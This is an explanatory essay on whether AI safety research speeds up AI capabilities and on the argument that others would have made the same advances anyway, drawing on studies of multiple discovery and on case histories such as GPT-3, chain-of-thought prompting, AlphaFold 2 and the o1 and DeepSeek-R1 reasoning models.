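# Would someone else have found it anyway? Replaceability and the capability side effects of AI safety research

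## What does "someone else would have found it anyway" claim?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to reduce the harm they could do. Some of it also makes the systems more capable, meaning that they can do more, whether or not anyone wants them to. Some of it makes them easier to sell, which brings in money to build the next ones. A capability side effect is an increase in capability, or in the pace of development, that results from safety research. People who think that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and that the world needs time to prepare for it, consider these side effects a drawback of the research.

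A common reply is that the harm is small because somebody else would soon have made the same advance. This reply depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if a team had not done the work, or had done it but not published it. If the reply is right, replaceability is high, meaning that others would have produced the same result without that person or team.

### Training, and where safety research enters it

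Much of the dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build them in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict how it continues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This processing power is called compute. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may add more questions of the same sort, because a text could continue that way.

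Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on written examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developers' software rewards or penalises them. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the reward. Where there is no such check, people can compare or rate the answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF to get models to do what people want, which is also what companies that sell chatbots want.

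Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but greatly affects performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Many safety methods are also post-training methods, so safety researchers and product developers often use the same tools, and improving those tools helps both groups.

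A method from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the overlap. Developers used to train chatbots to refuse requests that looked harmful. Such a refusal is all or nothing and depends on a guess about the user's intent, which works badly for dual-use questions, the ones that a chemistry student and a poisoner might put in the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges the answer instead. The model loses reward in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content, and it gains reward for being helpful, including indirectly, for instance by steering the user towards a safe alternative. OpenAI's researchers tested this in controlled experiments and in a comparison of two released models, GPT-5 and the older o3. Answers to dual-use questions became safer, the remaining failures became less severe, and the models became substantially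 more helpful. (GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training, so the controlled experiments are the better evidence on the method itself.)

This counts as a side effect even if the method taught the model nothing new, because it helped users get more out of abilities the model already had. A more useful product earns more, so a company with no interest in safety would still have had a reason to look for a similar method. The replaceability argument starts from reasons like this.

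### The argument and its premises

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, illustrated the argument with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another profession, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed most of the operations, so the surgeon's choice saved fewer than 100 lives. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), applies the idea to research. Whoever solves a mathematical question gives the world the answer somewhat earlier, and frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else.

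Applied to the side effects of safety research, the argument runs as follows:

1. The result was within reach of other people, who had the knowledge, skill and compute to produce it.
2. Those people had a reason to look for it, such as profit or scientific credit.
3. They would have reached it soon.
4. Therefore the work changed little.

A result can be within reach of a dozen laboratories and still go unproduced for years because nobody there thinks the question is worth asking. Laboratories with a strong motive may also fail to find it if the missing piece is an idea that few people are likely to have. Even when others have both the means and the motive, showing that they would have been quick takes separate evidence, such as a record of how fast rival laboratories arrived at similar results. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that having the result a little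 sooner makes little difference to anything that matters.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having at times presented the replaceability argument too simply, and for having used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The argument establishes that a person's true effect is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller. If the true effect is half the apparent one, a job that appears to do a great deal of harm may still do a lot. The article gives several reasons why the reduction may be small, and they apply fairly well to research. An employer may not find a substitute for a candidate who declines, and there may be nobody else to take up a line of research. A substitute may also be less good at the job, so that the rival method arrives on time but works worse. Finally, the person who would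 have filled the post does other work instead, which has its own effects.

Early in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two opposed statements applied the argument to RLHF. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing in part that others would have done it as it became commercially important. Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It described its opponents as believing that capability work matters little "if others are likely to do the same or similar work shortly after", and called this a dangerous argument.

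### At some time, soon, and without consequence

"It would have happened anyway" can mean at least three things, and people who use the phrase often slide from one to another.

The weakest reading of the claim is that somebody would eventually have found the result. This is very likely true of most useful methods, but it settles almost nothing, because someone who finds a method ten years before anyone else would have changes what happens in those ten years, even if its discovery was certain to come.

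A stronger reading adds that someone else would have made the discovery soon. Whether this is true depends on who else was working on the problem, what they planned to do, how far they had got, and what they lacked. Evidence that the idea was obvious in hindsight is of little help in judging this.

The strongest reading, and the one the conclusion requires, is that the delay would not have mattered. This differs from the claim about speed, because the length of a delay doesn't determine whether it matters. A method that arrives three months early may matter a good deal if a company uses that time to build a product on it and the product changes how much its rivals spend. But if nobody uses a method until the sixth year, it may matter very little that it arrived five years early.

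Bostrom used the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, to draw much the same distinction, in a passage that readers quoted and debated in the online discussion *2014 Fields Medals and Nevanlinna Prize anounced*. On Bostrom's account, a discovery makes information available sooner, and its value is the value of having the information sooner. This may be slight even when the information is important. Bostrom allowed that a small gain in time can be worth a great deal if people put the result to practical use at once, or build further work on it that is itself important and urgent. Some readers were indignant, and one objected that mathematics feeds into almost every other branch of science. That is a fair point, but Bostrom had already made an exception for results on which other work depends. The same reasoning applies to harm, so the harm done by discovering a dangerous method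 is the harm of the world having it sooner.

How much earlier a result arrives also depends on whose absence one imagines. Suppose ten safety researchers are close to the same result and nobody else is. Each is replaceable, since the other nine would have found it, but the ten together are not. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay on which safety work is worth funding, warns that people often consider too small a group in their counterfactuals. It suggests, while calling the point debatable, that members of the effective altruism movement (which funds much safety research) should compare their work with what people outside the movement would have done. Asking what everyone else would have done is relevant for a researcher deciding whether to publish one paper, but misleading for a funder deciding whether to support a whole field.

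### Bring-forward time and the basic estimate

The bring-forward time of a result is how much earlier it arrived than it would have arrived without the work. If a team publishes a method in January and another team would have published it in July, the bring-forward time is six months. It does not follow that advanced AI arrives six months sooner, because progress has many other sources, among them better chips, more money, more data and all the other methods. A simple estimate allows for this:

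shift in the date of advanced AI = bring-forward time × share of overall progress that depends on the result

"Advanced AI" here means whatever level of capability one is concerned about. The share is the fraction of its progress that the field would lose while it lacked the method.

Suppose safety researchers find a method six months before someone else would have, and the method accounts for 2% of the field's progress. If the field makes 100 units of progress a month with the method and 98 without it, finding it early adds 12 units over the six months. After that, the field would have had the method anyway and moved at 100 units a month, so the lead stays at 12 units. At that speed, 12 units of progress takes 0.12 months, so advanced AI arrives a little under four days earlier.

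The shift in this example is small mainly because the share is small. If progress would have stopped completely without the method, the share would be 100% and the date would move by the full six months. With a share of 20% and a bring-forward time of two years, the shift is almost five months. Both inputs are hard to measure, and their errors multiply. If both were actually three times the assumed values, the shift would be about 33 days instead of four, and if both were a third of the assumed values, it would be less than half a day.

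A defence based on the most likely case can leave out most of the expected effect. If there was a 90% chance that others would have found the method in two months and a 10% chance that they would have taken five years, then someone else would very probably have found it almost at once. On average, though, the discovery was still brought forward by 7.8 months, six of which come from the unlikely five-year wait.

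The estimate also assumes that the early gain remains a fixed lead after others catch up. The lead could grow if finding one method early helps people find the next one early too; Conjecture's objection is of this kind. It could shrink if some other bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, determines the date. The estimate also leaves out any effect of the early discovery on the researchers who would otherwise have made it. If they spend the months they saved on other capability work, the true shift is larger than the formula gives.

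The formula counts what a result contributes to the technology but leaves out the attention it attracts. A striking paper or product can persuade investors, governments and talented students that a field deserves their money or time. This effect may have little to do with the technical content. A method that accounts for 2% of progress could attract enough new spending to speed up all the rest, and a rival's version, published six months later with less publicity, might not have done so.

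The date when advanced AI arrives also doesn't show how many companies are racing to build it at that point. Suppose that an early result brings advanced AI forward by only four days but convinces two more large companies to build it. More developers would then all have to agree before any of them could safely slow down, and each would have a smaller lead over its nearest rival, leaving less time for testing.

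## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

The claim that someone else would soon have found a result often rests on historical examples. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Sociologists call it a multiple discovery when two or more people or teams reach the same result independently. Replaceability is generally high if most research is like this, but the argument needs other support if these famous cases are exceptions.

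### Lists of examples

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that the sociologist Robert Merton later assembled 264 cases, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton found 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, named about twenty people who had independently reached the same idea about discovery over the previous century or so, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

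A list of examples, however long, can't show how common multiple discovery is without the total number of discoveries it was drawn from. The 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas listed would be about half of all important inventions if there were 300 in total, but only about half of one per cent if there were 30,000. Compilers also find their cases in histories of famous discoveries, where priority disputes are well documented, but they miss people who were close to a result and gave up when a rival published it.

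Merton relied heavily on these missing cases. In his view, all discoveries are in principle multiples, and those made only once need a special explanation. One of his better pieces of evidence, given in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people later made them again. But as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes him, Merton also held that single discoveries are merely "forestalled multiples". If every discovery with one known author counts as a multiple that somebody cut short, no list could show the theory to be wrong.

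### Studies that estimate a rate

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews five studies that start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents rather than a list of striking cases.

The oldest survey, which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom carried out in 1966 and reported in *Competition in Science* (1974), covered 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of those who replied, 63% said that another scientist had published their result first at some point in their career, and 16% said that this had happened more than once. On their current work, 1.2% had already been beaten to publication. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% per project, assuming that people were on average halfway through.

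The best data come from structural biology, whose practitioners work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein's shape has one right answer, so it is easy to tell when two teams are after the same thing. Journals require authors to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the dates to find races in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public, and so could not have copied it. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects. The chance that a rival would get its structure out first during the months between deposit and release was 2.9%. (Biologists expected far worse. In a survey, 822 of them put the chance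 at 27% on average for a very promising project, while the records gave 8% for comparable ones.)

In one of these races, the bring-forward time was short. Teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University were working on the structure of the same pair of linked proteins. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine but deposited its structure a week after Irvine did, in April 2013. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have waited about two months longer for the structure.

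The other three studies, as Clancy reports them, rely on less direct signs:

- Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms new to evolutionary medicine, since a new term often means that somebody has borrowed an idea from another field. Of 3,488 terms that entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use, 197, or 5.6%, appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of these papers probably shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% more plausible.
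- Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927. Simple division gives about 0.04%. But the method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full. If just one paper in a hundred qualified, there would be nearly four pairs for every hundred eligible papers.
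- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 decisions in US patent interferences, the proceedings that used to settle which of two applicants had invented something first. Clancy compares these with some 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%.

The patent figure very likely understates independent invention, because an inventor who finds a rival's patent before applying has little reason to apply. Most of the difference between 0.02% and 5% probably reflects what each method can detect. For academic research, a few per cent per project is the most defensible estimate.

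### From losing a race to rediscovery

These rates describe how often two teams work on the same thing at once. The replaceability argument depends on the bring-forward time instead. Clancy gets from one to the other with a simple model. Suppose a project takes a year, and that during this year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes the result. Now suppose the researcher drops the idea, and everyone else's chance of publishing it stays the same from year to year. Call this yearly chance *h*. The chance that nobody publishes in a given year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that nobody does so for *n* years in a row is

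(1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance *h* | Nobody finds it in 1 year | In 5 years | In 20 years | Time until the odds of rediscovery are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 99% | 96% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 6 months |

The 0.8% row corresponds to Clancy's rough upper estimate for patents. From the number of later applications that examiners rejected for lack of novelty, he estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a decade. The 2.5% row corresponds to the academic studies. At that rate, an idea that its discoverer abandons will more likely than not go 20 years without being rediscovered. Clancy guesses that the rate for an important idea might be 10%, which would make rediscovery within 20 years very likely.

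A 20-year horizon is far too long for the defence of capability side effects. Someone who says that others would have found a method within six months, and means only that this was as likely as not, is assuming a 75% chance of rediscovery within a year. Even Clancy's figure for important ideas implies only a 10% chance. A 75% chance is possible, but the person making the claim has to show that the field was unusually close to the result.

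The model's result depends on the period the rate covers. If the 2–3% covers a two-year project rather than a single year, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years rises to 74–82%. The protein data suggest a higher annual rate. Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the two to six months between deposit and release, which would come to between 6% and 16% a year if the risk were steady. With a typical gap of four months, the rate would be about 8.5% a year, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years would fall to 17%. So 2.5% a year looks too low for finished protein structures.

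### Does the chance stay constant?

*h* is unlikely to stay the same for 20 years. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device much like the transistor. According to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the materials of the time would almost certainly have made a working one impossible. Bell Labs had one by 1948. The chance that anyone would build a transistor was close to zero for years and then became substantial. The chance can also fall, because researchers move on to other subjects. A rate measured while at least one team is working on an idea probably comes from a period when the necessary tools exist and the subject is in fashion, so projecting it 20 years ahead could overstate the odds of rediscovery. For an idea that arrives before its tools, today's rate would understate those odds.

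Differences between ideas matter more. Suppose one idea in ten has a 20% chance of being rediscovered each year and the other nine have a 0.6% chance each. The average is still about 2.5%. After 20 years, the first idea would have about a 1% chance of remaining unfound, while each of the others would have an 89% chance. On average, 80% of the ideas would still be unfound, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance of rediscovery.

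The data on multiple discoveries do look uneven in this way. If every idea had the same chance of being found, the number of independent discoverers per idea would follow a Poisson distribution, and ideas with very many discoverers would be very rare. Li and colleagues found far more such cases than a Poisson distribution would produce in Merton's data, Simonton's data and the Protein Data Bank.

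They also claim that different scientists make the same breakthroughs independently, and that breakthroughs are therefore inevitable, but their large-scale evidence for this is weaker. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that seemed to have displaced an earlier work, and counted papers as the same discovery if they had displaced the same one. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But two papers can displace the same work without containing the same idea. The analysis also relies on a disputed citation measure, the disruption index. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects any attempt to infer breakthroughs from citation patterns. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the index can also miss simultaneous breakthroughs when one discoverer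 cites the other.

### Importance seen in advance and importance seen afterwards

Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors. To test this, they predicted how many citations each protein structure would bring, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, so the competition itself could not have made a structure look important. Clancy reports that structures with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams, and that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

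The number of teams looking for a result strongly affects *h*. If each team has a 10% chance of finding it in a given year and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten teams and 96% with thirty. Real teams are less independent because they read the same papers and share the same assumptions, so they may all overlook the same thing.

Major inventions seem to fit the pattern. Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, several people had described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt, and 72 had several successes or near-successes. Lemley likewise concludes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and adds that the exceptions often come from accidents or errors in an experiment.

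These figures are much higher than a few per cent, but they don't show that a substitute would have come quickly. Potter includes attempts at the electric telegraph from 1804 and 1816, though Samuel Morse didn't begin work until 1832. The sample also contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out any idea that everyone missed.

Clancy distinguishes ideas that look important in advance from those whose importance is clear only in retrospect. Many people pursue the first kind, so if one team gives up, another is likely to succeed. The second kind may have only one person working on it, and if that person stops, it could be a very long time before someone else makes the discovery. Pievani, in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, describes how the French chemist Edouard Benedictus dropped a flask in the early 1900s and noticed that it didn't shatter. A dried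 film of collodion was holding the pieces together. Benedictus put the flask in a cupboard and came back to it only when the growing car market created a need for safety glass. Before then, few people had any reason to look for such a material.

Potter doubts that this is much of a danger, because his sample includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and multiples were still common. He calls this weak evidence because he did not compare the rate of multiples among these inventions with the rate among those whose importance was clear from the start. Pievani warns of another problem, that hindsight makes a discovery seem to have been imminent.

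### Scientists cut off from each other

Rediscovery is hard to observe because once a result is published, people who might otherwise have found it themselves read about it and turn to something else. Wars and closed borders have occasionally kept results from spreading, and these cases give better evidence of what researchers do when they don't know about a result.

The First World War split science into an Allied and a German-led camp, and a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers followed. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that scientists cited recent foreign work less after 1914 and that paper titles grew less alike. According to Clancy's account of the study, enemy journals arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. The two camps' subjects drifted further apart each year of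 the war. If science had followed a fixed path, the camps should have kept producing much the same papers. But title similarity is a crude measure. It shows that the camps chose different topics, but not whether either side missed a particular result for long.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* how the Soviet government controlled travel, foreign publication and letters to varying degrees between 1922 and 1992. The two communities came to specialise in very different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, although Americans published about three times as many papers overall. In statistics, Soviet mathematicians published only 0.06 papers for every American one.

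Some of the gap came from money and politics rather than the difficulty of the ideas. Soviet mathematicians lacked money for computing, and statistics was politically dangerous. But Borjas and Doran also give a large role to chance. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did much less in the subjects Kolmogorov and Arnold developed than the size of the American community would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor, Raoul Bott and their students produced work on the topology of manifolds that was "never replicated in the Soviet Union". When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

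So a capable community can go without another's results for decades, even in a field where most of the work needs little equipment. However, Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total output of mathematics in America. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that each side may have found them independently. To help decide between these explanations, he proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and counting how many had an American equivalent.

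### What carries over to machine learning

None of these rates comes from machine learning, where researchers share findings earlier than in structural biology. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said that they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. Machine-learning researchers commonly post theirs as preprints as soon as they are ready, so thousands of people can work from the same recent ideas and see the same next steps. The field is also crowded, and a method that improves a product can be worth a great deal of money. For a problem that everyone recognises as important, these conditions should raise the yearly chance of rediscovery well above 2.5%, perhaps high enough that rediscovery within months is realistic.

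Counts of identical discoveries may also understate replaceability in machine learning. A protein has one shape, but an engineer who wants a model to follow instructions can choose among several methods, so a rival only needs to find one that works about as well. Fast preprints make replaceability harder to study, because a team that sees its idea in someone else's preprint may drop the project and leave no record that it was close.

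Crowding and rewards raise *h* only for problems that people already want to solve, and nobody may have been looking for a given capability side effect. Before its commercial value is apparent, such a result resembles Benedictus's flask, and *h* may be close to zero however many laboratories there are. Once the value is plain, *h* may jump. Without the original discovery, the world would therefore have waited for others to see that the idea was worth pursuing, and then for them to make it work. Records of how fast rival laboratories matched a language model whose value was already plain are evidence only about the second delay.

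## How quickly do AI labs rediscover or copy an idea?

Rival laboratories have often matched a new AI system within months, which seems to suggest that no single discoverer makes much difference. But most of these rivals had seen the original before they finished their own version. The evidence mixes three waiting times:

- Rediscovery: how long others take to find a result that its discoverers have kept to themselves.
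- Copying after publication: how long others take once a paper explains the method.
- Copying after a demonstration: how long others take when they can see that something works, but its makers haven't explained how.

A team deciding whether to do or publish a piece of work needs to know the first of these. It is also the hardest to observe, because a secret result has no public date to count from.

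### GPT-3 after publication

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main idea was scale. Four months earlier, OpenAI's researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its size, data and compute increase. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up, using case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models.

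DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

Neither number accurately measures how long copying takes. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so some of the work behind Gopher was independent of GPT-3. The seven-month figure also counts only to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020. DeepMind published nothing about the model for another year, so the gap between the GPT-3 and Gopher papers was 19 months.

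Meta's 23 months, by contrast, overstate how long copying takes. Cottier estimates that Meta spent 78 days producing the model and about four more months publishing the paper, so about 16 months passed before it began. An exact copy brings a research team little credit, and most developers preferred to build something larger or different. Cottier counts nine models of GPT-3's class that came before OPT-175B, none of them an explicit replication. Waiting also saved money, largely because chips improved. The final training run cost roughly $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B.

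Developers were slow to match GPT-3 for different reasons. DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the engineers, but Cottier thinks they were held back by not realising how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, understood this and tried to replicate GPT-3, but could not get enough chips. Cottier is 85% confident that for two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model in GPT-3's class came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state body. The claim that others would have built GPT-3 therefore applies to only a small number of firms.

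### If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret

Without the two OpenAI papers, Cottier guesses, six months would have passed before anyone else found either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90% interval runs from 1 to 18 months. If the chance of discovery stays constant over time, a median wait of half a year corresponds to a rate of

ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 discoveries a year

or a 75% chance of rediscovery within a year. This is more than 50 times the rate implied by the 2.5% a year that Clancy's review suggests for academic projects, and 13 times the rate implied by Clancy's 10% for important ideas.

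The guess rests on thin evidence. Cottier first asked when people who followed the growth of training compute would have expected a model as large as GPT-3. The average trend pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. The upper edge of the trend, where the most ambitious projects tend to lie, pointed to a date only two months after it. A researcher who had trained large models thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

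0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier then cut the figure to six months, partly because interest in language models was already growing and partly because a former Google engineer wasn't surprised by GPT-3's scale. The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months, then used the same number for the wait until rediscovery, which is a different quantity. DeepMind trained Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, having read it. If the paper saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have taken about 13. The wait would then have been nearer 13 months than six, unless another developer was faster or somebody found the scaling laws before building the model. A 13-month median corresponds to a rate of about 0.64 a year, which is still some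 25 times the academic rate, but the chance of rediscovery within a year is only 47%.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI deliberately delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine, in both cases partly to keep powerful models out of wide use for longer. At a rate of 1.4 a year, a four-month delay carries a 37% chance that somebody else gets there first. One OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the wait was tense because a rival's paper could have appeared at any moment, though none did. The next public model of GPT-3's class, from the Korean company Naver, came a year after GPT-3, and its developers had OpenAI's paper to work from. Cottier concludes that developers should examine more carefully whether they really are in a race to publish.

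### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model often fails when it has to give the result of a long calculation in one go. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* explains that this happens because the model has no separate scratch space for intermediate results. But the model can use the text it has already written as scratch space, so writing out its steps can let it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

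Two papers made the technique famous. In January 2022 a team at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to set it off. In May another team got a similar effect with the sentence "Let's think step by step". (The second paper is so well known that Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, credits it with introducing the trick.)

According to Conjecture, hobbyists had found that language models could be prompted to write out their steps long before Google's paper. Conjecture says the technique was known to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, and took "a few years" to spread further. Conjecture gives no dates and cites no documents, and "a few years" is probably too long, because writing out steps does little for small models and GPT-3 came out only 20 months before Google's paper.

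Even a one-year wait would be remarkable for an idea this easy to test. Matching GPT-3 took millions of dollars, whereas anyone with access to a large model could have tried chain-of-thought prompting in an afternoon. Laboratories also had a motive to find it. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI released 8,500 grade-school maths word problems a few months before Google's paper, along with a paper on a different technique for solving them. Its researchers were therefore already working on the weakness that the hobbyists' trick addresses. Laboratories responded quickly once the trick was public. Conjecture says they began training models to reason in this way, with significant gains in capability.

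On this account, the trick resembled Benedictus's flask, even though many well-paid people worked in the field. This case may be more relevant than GPT-3 to the replaceability of safety research, since many capability side effects are also tricks that are cheap to try rather than models that are expensive to train.

### AlphaFold 2

In November 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a biennial contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined the approach to the other contestants but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By June 2021, academics led by David Baker at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which used related ideas and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

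Baker's group took about seven months to get most of the way to DeepMind's accuracy. It knew what result was possible and had an outline of the method to work from. It was also already among the best in the field and had its own software to build on, so this is how long a very strong follower needed. We can't infer from this when anyone would have reached that accuracy if DeepMind had not entered the contest.

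### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are a more recent and more commercial case of copying after a demonstration. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics exam, at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

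OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, but it disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason. Charts in the announcement showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think. The announcement also included several complete chains of thought. In ordinary use, OpenAI hid the chains of thought from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

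Rivals soon announced similar models. In November 2024 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K0-math. KrASIA reported that in Moonshot's own tests the model matched OpenAI's publicly available reasoning models at mathematics, though on two of the harder problem sets it reached only 90% and 83% of the scores of o1-mini, the smaller OpenAI model. In January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1. It beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Anyone could download the model, and a paper described how DeepSeek had trained it.

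The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turned out to be simple. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, starting from a base model it already had. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct result and for using the required format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

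advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it began to pause, write "wait", and correct itself.

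OpenAI's researchers had seen the same behaviour, but reaching it took them far longer. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown describes years of research, much of which led nowhere. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years building specialised systems for mathematics before a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. Followers could skip those dead ends because they knew from o1 which direction worked. In the same month as R1, Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, which took much the same stripped-down approach and scored 77.5% on the AIME. Like R1, it did without the elaborate search procedures and step-by-step graders that many researchers had thought necessary.

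DeepSeek already had a strong base model, though, and its researchers had described the group-comparison procedure in early 2024, months before o1. The reasoning stage was also cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A follower with a good base model could afford to try several versions of the idea, which nobody could do with GPT-3 in 2020.

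It is also disputed whether DeepSeek worked out R1's method itself. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a shortcut called distillation. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI*, reported second-hand that OpenAI researchers suspected rivals of training on o1's output. If DeepSeek did use distillation, the four months would show how fast a company can learn from a product it can buy, but would be weak evidence of its ability to find the method.

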